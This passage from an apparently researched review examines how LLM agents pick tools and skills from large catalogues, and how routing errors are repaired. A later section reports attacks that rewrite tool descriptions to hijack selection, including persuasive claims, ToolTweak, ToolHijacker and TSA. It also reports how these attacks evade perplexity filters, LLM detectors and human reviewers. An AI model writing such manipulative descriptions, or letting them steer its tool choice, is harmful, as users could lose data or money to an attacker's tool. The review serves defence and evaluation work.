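| Invented, GPT-5.4 | 56.1% | 42.1% | 52.5% |
| Invented, GPT-5.1 | 57.4% | 40.6% | 51.9% |
| Invented, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.8% | 45.9% | 55.9% |
| Live, GPT-5.4 | 42.2% | 27.9% | 44.4% |
| Live, GPT-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.2% | 46.0% |
| Live, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.6% | 32.2% | 45.5% |

Live requests were harder for all three models, and the researchers mention misspellings, fragments and unclear intentions. A test using only invented requests would have considerably overstated this assistant's performance. Newer models have since replaced all three and may have a higher baseline.

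Some of the decline does users no harm. As the catalogue grew, the average number of valid tools per invented request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2, so a model that picked one valid email tool lost recall for leaving out the others. Leaving out valid tools doesn't lower precision, but GPT-5.4's precision also fell, from 68% with 51 tools to 60% with 584, which means a larger share of the tools it chose were wrong.

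The paper sorts those wrong choices by type. With all 584 tools on the list, GPT-5.4 chose a general-purpose bundle when the request called for a specific one in 19% of its selections. These make up about half of its wrong selections, and the 19% is the closest figure in these studies to a direct count of black-hole capture in a real product's catalogue. Confusion between similar tools accounted for only about 3% of selections, partly because the labels count equivalent tools as correct. Comparing only near neighbours in this catalogue would miss most of the capture.

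When an embedding search shortlisted the 20 tools closest to each request and the model chose among those, the general bundles' share fell from 19% to 4%. A general assistant's description probably matches few specific requests closely, so it often wouldn't make the shortlist. But the search also left out the tools needed for 9% of requests, and selections from an entirely wrong subject area rose from 14% to 17%. The shortlist raised F1 by 10.4 points on the full set of requests, but by only 3.1 points on the 731 whose targets were present at every catalogue size. Shortlisting by word matching gave an F1 of 32.8%, lower than with no shortlist, because office tools share so much vocabulary.

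Better descriptions had little effect by comparison. Gillespie and Perry added examples, tags and fuller text to each entry, which raised F1 by less than one point when the model chose among individual tools. When it chose among bundles, F1 rose by 1.2 points with 20 bundles and 4.2 with 110.

They don't test why the gain was so small, but their other results suggest some reasons. GPT-5.4's main problem with the full list was missing valid tools, and the list still has 584 entries however long each one is. Where Gmail and Outlook can both do the job, more detail about each gives the model no reason to prefer one. The enrichment also seems to have described each tool by itself, which helped much less in the *Skill++* trial than describing how a skill differs from its neighbours. The Superhuman result is therefore a good reason to doubt that extra detail will fix a crowded catalogue, but it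 is much weaker evidence about boundary rewriting.

### Updating, merging and discarding

The Alibaba assistant starts from a photo. A user who uploads a picture of a lamp may want to buy it, find others in the same style, or learn what it is, and each purpose has its own skills. Hu and colleagues sample the router's decisions from live traffic and compare them with human labellers' choices. A model then sorts the failures into three causes: the description doesn't make clear whether the request belongs to the skill, no suitable skill exists, or the system has misread the image. The large majority of failures came from unclear descriptions.

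Each round of repair updates a description, merges two skills or discards one. The system keeps a change only if overall F1 on a separate validation set doesn't fall. After up to four rounds, F1 on 1,000 live requests rose from 65.5% to 78.0%. This is stronger evidence than the Microsoft result because the requests came from users and the system started with model-written skills that people had reviewed but that still contained real errors. However, F1 also counts requests that reach no suitable skill, so it doesn't measure the hijack rate alone.

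According to the paper, most of the improvement came from updating descriptions. The paper gives no separate figures for merging or discarding, so its results don't show whether removing an overly general skill helps.

A model shown only failures may narrow a tool's description too far. For example, if the router sends several photos of lamps to product search when the users wanted to learn about the lamps, the model might exclude lamps from product search altogether. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues also show the model correctly routed cases and ask it which features of the image support the choice and what rule the choice confirms. A photo from someone who did want to buy a lamp would give the model evidence for keeping lamps in the description and looking for a better distinction.

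They didn't run the process without the correct cases, so it is unclear how much those cases help. Zhou and colleagues did leave them out, which made no real difference on ToolBench, where half of the validation requests needed the tool, so over-narrowing would have lowered the score. On the Microsoft agent, the average was 0.7 points lower without them, which is within the usual variation.

The rule for accepting changes prevents a drop in the overall score, but not in the score for each skill. In this case, F1 rose for all five types of request, including by 3.1 points for finding an exact product and by 18.5 for questions about what a photo shows. The score for an individual skill could still have fallen, because each type can include several skills.

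The Alibaba study also gives an idea of how much misrouting harms tool use. A separate model graded how sensibly the assistant used its tools, on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant scored 54.4 without any skills, 46.7 with the first set of skills, and 55.3 after the routing was repaired. Hu and colleagues explain that a wrong skill leads the assistant to make unsuitable tool calls, whereas an assistant with no skill relies on its general judgement. The recovery after the repair supports this explanation, although the repaired skills scored barely higher than no skills until later work improved their bodies.

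Alibaba ran a live experiment in which one group of users read more of the assistant's answers and returned more often than the other. Both groups had the repaired routing and only the skills' bodies differed, so the experiment isn't evidence about descriptions.

### What developers advise

OpenAI recommends that each skill's description include a short block saying when to use the skill and when not to, with a few concrete cases it doesn't cover. Its evidence comes from Glean, a company that sells workplace search. When Glean first introduced skill-based routing, skills triggered about 20% less often in targeted tests. Triggering recovered after Glean added negative examples and unusual cases to the descriptions. Glean gives much the same account. Saying what a skill *doesn't* cover helped even though the problem was skills that didn't load. Neither company says how many requests the tests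 used or whether captures also fell.

Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skills for Claude* suggests narrowing the description of a skill that loads too often or adding an exclusion clause, and its example names the skill to use instead. Alibaba's process did something similar by itself, adding three to five excluded situations to a skill, each with a place to send the request. The guide also tells users to reconsider their selection if they have more than 20 to 50 skills enabled, but it offers no measurements to support either recommendation.

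The guide aims for a skill to load on 90% of relevant requests, a target it calls aspirational, and proposes testing with 10 to 20 of them. Even 18 successes out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The guide's sample requests that shouldn't load the skill include a question about the weather in San Francisco. The Agent Skills guide dismisses a nearly identical question as too easy to be useful. This is right, because a skill that wrongly loads on requests meant for related skills would still pass such a test. The Agent Skills guide also advises setting aside about 40% of the test requests while rewriting the description, then choosing the final version by its score on those. With the 20 requests it suggests, only about eight would be left for that choice.

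Anthropic also offers a program that suggests edits to a skill's description, to make the skill less likely to load when it isn't needed or fail to load when it is. Anthropic says the program improved triggering for five of the six public skills it was tried on, but doesn't give the rates.

Some of the advice on writing descriptions could cause hijacking. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* warns against vague descriptions such as "Helps with documents", but under one of its example descriptions, Claude should use a PDF skill whenever the user mentions PDFs, forms or document extraction. With that wording, the invented office assistant would pick the PDF skill for the supplier's invoice and for many of the requests meant for pdf-export. The wording is risky when a user has four document skills, though it is fine when they have only one.

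Anthropic also gives different advice on how much a tool and a skill should cover. Its tool documentation recommends combining related operations into one tool with a parameter for the action, since fewer tools leave less ambiguity. For skills, it prefers several focused ones to a single large one. Both recommendations can be reasonable, though a combined tool moves part of the choice into a parameter, where the model can still get it wrong. A combined skill loads instructions that most requests don't need. Anthropic gives no figures for selection errors in either case.

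Anthropic's most relevant measurements are in *Writing effective tools for agents*, which advises giving each tool a distinct purpose and a name that shows which service it belongs to. Claude revised Anthropic's internal Slack and Asana tools, and its versions did better on held-out tasks than those written by staff. But Claude could change how the tools worked as well as their descriptions, and the tests scored task completion, so the results don't isolate the effect of descriptions on tool selection.

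Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) draws on hundreds of skills in use inside the company and reports that those that try to cover several kinds of work confuse the agent. Staff log how often Claude loads each skill to find those that are popular and those that load less than expected. A black-hole skill would look popular in such a log unless someone also checked what users had asked for.

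## Descriptions written to attract selection

A tool author who knows what wording a router favours can use that wording to take requests from rivals. Researchers have mostly studied this with tools that do the same job, so that any change in selection must come from the text. Users in such a test would get the same result from either tool, but in practice an attacker's tool could also steal data or run up charges.

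### Two copies of one tool

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025, later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*), Faghih, Wang and colleagues took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each with the one tool it needed. They added a second copy of each tool, with the same parameters and an almost identical name, and edited only the copy's description. The model saw both tools and could call either or both.

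Each request ran twice, with the two tools in opposite orders, because position alone had a large effect. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly for 80.2% of requests and the second for 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second tool correctly.

The table shows the ratio of the edited copy's correct uses to the original's. The last column averages results from ten models on a larger set of requests.

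| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | Ten models, edited against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims superiority and urges use | 7.48 | 7.84 | 81.8% against 7.3% |
| Claims active maintenance | 4.28 | 1.76 | 61.8% against 30.5% |
| Adds a usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 | 53.2% against 31.5% |
| Claims a well-known company's trust | 1.31 | 1.06 | 55.1% against 39.4% |
| Claims 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 | 51.8% against 43.6% |
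| Makes the text longer | 1.32 | 1.01 | 48.1% against 39.0% |
| Uses a professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 | 46.6% against 44.0% |
| Combines several edits | 12.19 | 11.22 | 56.3% against 18.3% |

Adding one sentence to a tool's description claiming that the tool was superior had far more effect on selection than any other single edit. Adding more persuasive edits didn't always help. The reasoning model o4-mini used the copy with that sentence for 87.2% of requests and never used the original, but with the combined edits it used the copy for only 45.4% and the original for 37.8%.

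Claims about the number of users had a small effect. For GPT-4.1, a claim of 10,000 users gave a ratio of 1.25 to 1 and a claim of 10 million gave 1.27, so the size of the number hardly mattered. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratios were 1.02 and 0.98. Qwen nearly always chose the first tool listed, and a user count couldn't overcome this effect of position, but it might still affect Qwen's choices in a list where position had less influence.

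The GPT-4.1 ratio somewhat understates the preference, because the model often called both copies. When the edited description claimed 10,000 users, the model used the edited copy correctly for 56.8% of requests, the original for 45.3%, and at least one of them for 78.9%, so it must have used both correctly for about 23%. When it used only one correctly, that was the edited copy about 1.5 times as often as the original.

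### Praise for a tool that can't do the job

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested ordinary sales language on two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. The language was uncheckable praise, such as calling a tool world-class or popular with developers. In the main comparison, the descriptions compared were the same length. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of selections by 43 percentage points for mini and 44 for nano. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, raised it by about 40 points for mini but only 28 for nano.

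Wang also added praise to tools that couldn't do what the user had asked. If a tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it. But if its numeric limit was too low, such as 5 search results for a request that needed 15, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. These are clear cases of hijacking, since only the other tool could serve the request. Nano did worst on file sizes, where the two tools' limits were 5 MB and 2 GB and the file was 300 MB. On applications that Wang had held back for a final test, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 5% to 31%, while mini made none.

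An earlier, exploratory test by Wang included larger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a sales-heavy description over a neutral one in 68% of trials, compared with 95% for DeepSeek-V3. The sales-heavy description was also longer and implied extra abilities, so praise may not fully explain why the models chose it.

Commercial tools have descriptions like this too. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two services that fetch programming documentation, Context7 and Exa. Exa's description praised the quality of its results and strongly encouraged models to use it for any code-related task, so a model could choose Exa even when the user had asked for Context7 by name. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

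### Attacks that tune the text automatically

Three security studies have a program search for wording that gets a tool selected, rather than relying on fixed phrases. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used groups of five interchangeable tools, much like the *BiasBusters* experiment on position. Before the attack, each tool received about 20% of selections. Tuning one tool's name and description raised its share to 34% on Llama 3.1, 49% on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 82% on DeepSeek. Its share averaged 56% across six models.

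A fixed persuasive text based on Faghih and colleagues' edits did even better, averaging 65% and reaching 89% on Grok 3 Mini, so attacking an undefended system doesn't take much skill.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; later appeared at the security conference NDSS) introduces ToolHijacker, an attack on systems that search a tool library for a shortlist before the model chooses a tool. The attacker needs no access to the target system's search engine, model or library. On one benchmark, tool descriptions prepared with Llama 3.3 70B made GPT-4o select the attacker's tool in 96.4% of attempts. The tool reached the shortlist every time, so the search stage gave no protection.

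ToolHijacker's descriptions contain obvious commands, which a careful reader would notice. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, developed an attack called TSA that produces ordinary-looking text. They then tried several attacks on newer models that had played no part in preparing the descriptions. The table shows how often the attacker's tool won on their two benchmarks:

| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
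|---|---|---|
| Advertising-style rewording | 36% and 51% | 25% and 34% |
| ToolHijacker | 81% and 89% | 72% and 62% |
| TSA | 92% and 90% | 75% and 75% |

The attacker's tool imitated an honest one, so a plain copy would have been selected up to half the time by chance. TSA's selection rate of about 90% on GPT-5 was therefore a gain of roughly 40 points. In a separate test, TSA was selected 76% of the time when each request had three suitable honest tools and an even split would have given the attacker about 25%.

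The older ToolHijacker attack also worked well on both newer models. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than the much smaller Qwen model, so greater capability evidently doesn't make a model resistant by itself. Advertising-style rewording succeeded no more than about half the time, so the large effect of praise on GPT-5.4-mini and nano may not apply to every newer model. These rates could be higher or lower for GPT-5's stronger successors.

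### Neutral rewriting as a defence

If persuasive wording causes the problem, a directory or an agent could rewrite every description in neutral language before the router reads it. Sneh and colleagues tested this by having each model paraphrase all five descriptions objectively. The table shows the share of selections that went to the attacker's tool:

| Attack and defence | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS | Grok 3 Mini | Average of six models |
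|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed persuasive text, no defence | 68.6% | 76.4% | 89.4% | 65.0% |
| Fixed persuasive text, rewritten | 30.2% | 37.5% | 22.7% | 27.5% |
| ToolTweak, no defence | 81.6% | 73.6% | 50.7% | 55.7% |
| ToolTweak, rewritten | 48.6% | 63.3% | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| ToolTweak tuned against the defence, rewritten | 59.7% | 67.9% | 44.8% | 48.5% |

If all the tools were selected equally often, each would have a 20% share. Rewriting removed about five-sixths of the fixed text's advantage over that share, but less than half of ToolTweak's. When the attacker tuned the text against the defence, rewriting removed only about a fifth of the advantage. Neutral rewriting therefore works well against authors who boast about their tools, but poorly against an attacker who can test descriptions on a defended system.

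One reason may be that the defence didn't change tool names. ToolTweak changes a tool's name as well as its description, and Sneh and colleagues found that names strongly influenced selection. They didn't test whether neutral names would close the gap.

The experiment can't measure how much rewriting harms honest tools, because all five tools in a group could serve every request. A paraphrase that dropped an important limit would have gone unnoticed. Rewriting might also remove a true and useful claim, such as that someone still maintains the tool.

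Wang's results show how much neutral wording could achieve if it preserved every fact. In trials with numeric limits, nano chose the capable tool 49% of the time when the weaker tool's description included praise and 84% when it didn't. Moving the limits into separate labelled fields raised this only to 88%. For mini, removing the praise raised correct choices from 79% to 100% in the two applications tested. But Wang built the descriptions from separate pieces and could remove the praise without changing the facts, whereas a model rewriting somebody else's text has to separate the facts from the praise.

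Telling the router about commercial promotion helped less reliably. A "Sponsored" label lowered the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models Wang tested, and had almost no effect on the fifth, DeepSeek-V3. A general warning that some tools were commercial partners affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 12 points.

### Filters and human reviewers

A filter is meant to block suspicious descriptions instead of rewriting them. One simple kind uses *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. It works on strings of odd characters, but persuasive prose reads like ordinary text. ToolTweak's descriptions had slightly lower perplexity on average than the originals, and the two sets of scores overlapped almost completely. Shi and colleagues set a similar filter to block fewer than 1% of legitimate tools, and it missed 85.7% of the malicious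 descriptions from one version of ToolHijacker.

Asking a language model to look for manipulation works better against obvious commands than against subtler wording. In Dai and colleagues' tests, such a detector caught 85.3% of ToolHijacker's descriptions but none of TSA's. Four other detectors, built for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard for connecting agents to software), caught at most 4.25% of TSA's. People who ranked six descriptions from most to least suspicious found TSA's about as suspicious as the honest one (average ranks of 4.00 and 4.03). The detection results don't include the share of honest descriptions that each detector would block.

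*Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone publishes a skill and a reusable prompt that matches it. The attack works only if the user has installed the skill and copied the prompt. The attack raised the skill's share of selections from 15.2% to 63.5% across eight models. Human reviewers blocked it in 2.9% of their judgements, compared with 91.4% for text that openly told the model which skill to use.

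Two filters, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, reduced the attacker's share only to about 47%, so a directory that used either one in this way would still let most of the captures through. The filters also blocked 26.5% and 37.5% of legitimate inputs, respectively.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of detection. It describes a defence called Tool-Guard, which checks whether a description is suspicious and whether it fits the user's task. The paper argues that a harmful description must be explicit enough to influence the model but subtle enough to pass the check, and that these aims conflict. Some attacks still succeeded when the attacker knew the defence and tuned the description to evade it.

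Influence and subtlety probably do conflict in descriptions that carry a harmful instruction. The conflict seems much weaker when the attacker only wants a tool to be selected, since TSA influenced selection and also evaded the detectors that Dai and colleagues tried.

A high selection rate doesn't prove manipulation. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, clearly written descriptions received most selections, so a filter for unusually popular tools would also flag tools whose authors had simply written better documentation.

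### When the source is false

Boundary rewriting assumes that its source text is true. Suppose invoice-reader checks that the tax on an invoice is right, and document-assistant's author falsely claims that document-assistant does too. A neutral paraphrase would tone down the claim but keep it. A boundary rewrite could do more damage, because a method that bases exclusions on the neighbours' descriptions, as *Skill++* does, might add "does not cover tax checks" to invoice-reader's description. Requests for tax checks would then go to document-assistant, which can't do them.

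Rewriting from a skill's body is safer, because the agent will actually follow those instructions. For a tool, the equivalent is its code. Ye and colleagues' system, TRUSTDESC, ignores the author's description and writes a new one in three steps:

1. It finds the code that the tool can actually reach and discards the rest.
2. A model describes what that code does. Before this, the system deletes the programmer's comments, shortens long names and removes promotional words, since an attacker could hide praise in any of them.
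3. The system turns the new description's claims into small tasks, runs the tool on them, and removes claims that turn out to be false.

The last step matters because the model makes mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead it. It wrote that one spreadsheet tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula. A test run produced an error, so the system corrected the description to say that the user must supply the sign.

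Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools from 12 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. An agent completed 84.1% of tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the generated ones, so most legitimate tools worked at least as well as before. Generating a description with Gemini 3 Flash took 26 seconds and cost 1.3 cents, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about 11 cents.

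The generated descriptions also helped the agent avoid worse tools. The agent chose a copy of a tool with one feature disabled only 18.8% of the time. It chose a copy with only the security checks removed 41.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected by chance. Missing features are evidently easier to detect from code than missing safeguards.

An attacker who controls the code can still choose its function and variable names. Over 15 rounds of tuning those names, the attacker's share of selections ranged from 44.7% to 67.4%, with no upward trend. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness. Chance may explain some of the variation, but an attacker could publish only the best of the 15 versions.

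A larger practical limit of the method is that a directory can't read a remote service's code unless the provider shares it. The researchers dropped eight of the 20 servers they first sampled because those servers ran remotely or needed paid accounts. Running a tool on test tasks shows only how it behaves in those tests, and the provider may change the tool after approval, so the check would need repeating. TRUSTDESC also describes each tool by itself, so boundary rewriting is still needed.

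### What directories forbid

Authors have little reason to stop boasting by themselves. Wang's incentive model supposes that praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by a factor κ. With two equal tools, a tool that alone uses praise receives this share of requests:

κ / (κ + 1).

For nano, κ was about 23, so if only one author adds praise, that tool's share rises from 50% to 96%. If the rival tool's description already contains praise, adding it raises the author's share from 4% to 50%, so the author gains 46 points either way. If both add praise, each tool gets 50% again, and both authors have spent effort for no gain. A rule that binds everyone can prevent this, as can a directory that removes the praise before the descriptions reach the router.

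Both OpenAI and Anthropic have rules on how tools may be described. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid descriptions that manipulate how a model selects other plugins, including telling it to prefer one plugin over others. They also ban unverifiable claims and comparisons with other products in a plugin's description, promotional words in tool names, and advice to trigger a tool beyond what the user intends. Descriptions must match what a tool does. OpenAI says it may remove plugins that break its rules, even after approving them.

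Anthropic's directory policy requires a narrow description of what a tool does and when to use it. The description must not interfere with Claude calling other tools or "create confusion or conflict" with other software in the directory. The rule against confusion or conflict could cover accidental capture by general skills as well as deliberate capture, though a developer can't control which similar tools others add later.

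These rules clearly cover the edit that worked best for Faghih and colleagues, which combined a claim that the tool is superior with a call to use it. They are harder to apply to TSA's descriptions, which look honest. A reviewer would have to check whether the tool matches its description.

Anthropic runs that kind of test on only some listings. According to its review criteria, Anthropic automatically scans each submitted connector (an MCP server that links Claude to another service) and by default lists it under a "Community" label. Reviewers run every tool only if Anthropic later selects the connector for its "Verified" label. Anthropic also warns that verification "isn't a security audit".

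There is little evidence of how strictly either company enforces its rules on descriptions. Anthropic says that 30% of rejections are for missing annotations, the labels that show whether a tool only reads data or can also change it. A program can easily detect a missing label, so this figure is weak evidence of how often reviewers catch a subtle claim to priority.

Anthropic also ranks its directory by usage. If captured requests count as usage, a tool that attracts them would rise in the ranking and gain more users. Faghih and colleagues suggest giving models a trusted third party's records of how tools have behaved in past use. That could help if the records showed whether each tool had done what the user wanted, but a simple count of calls would favour the tools with the most attractive descriptions.
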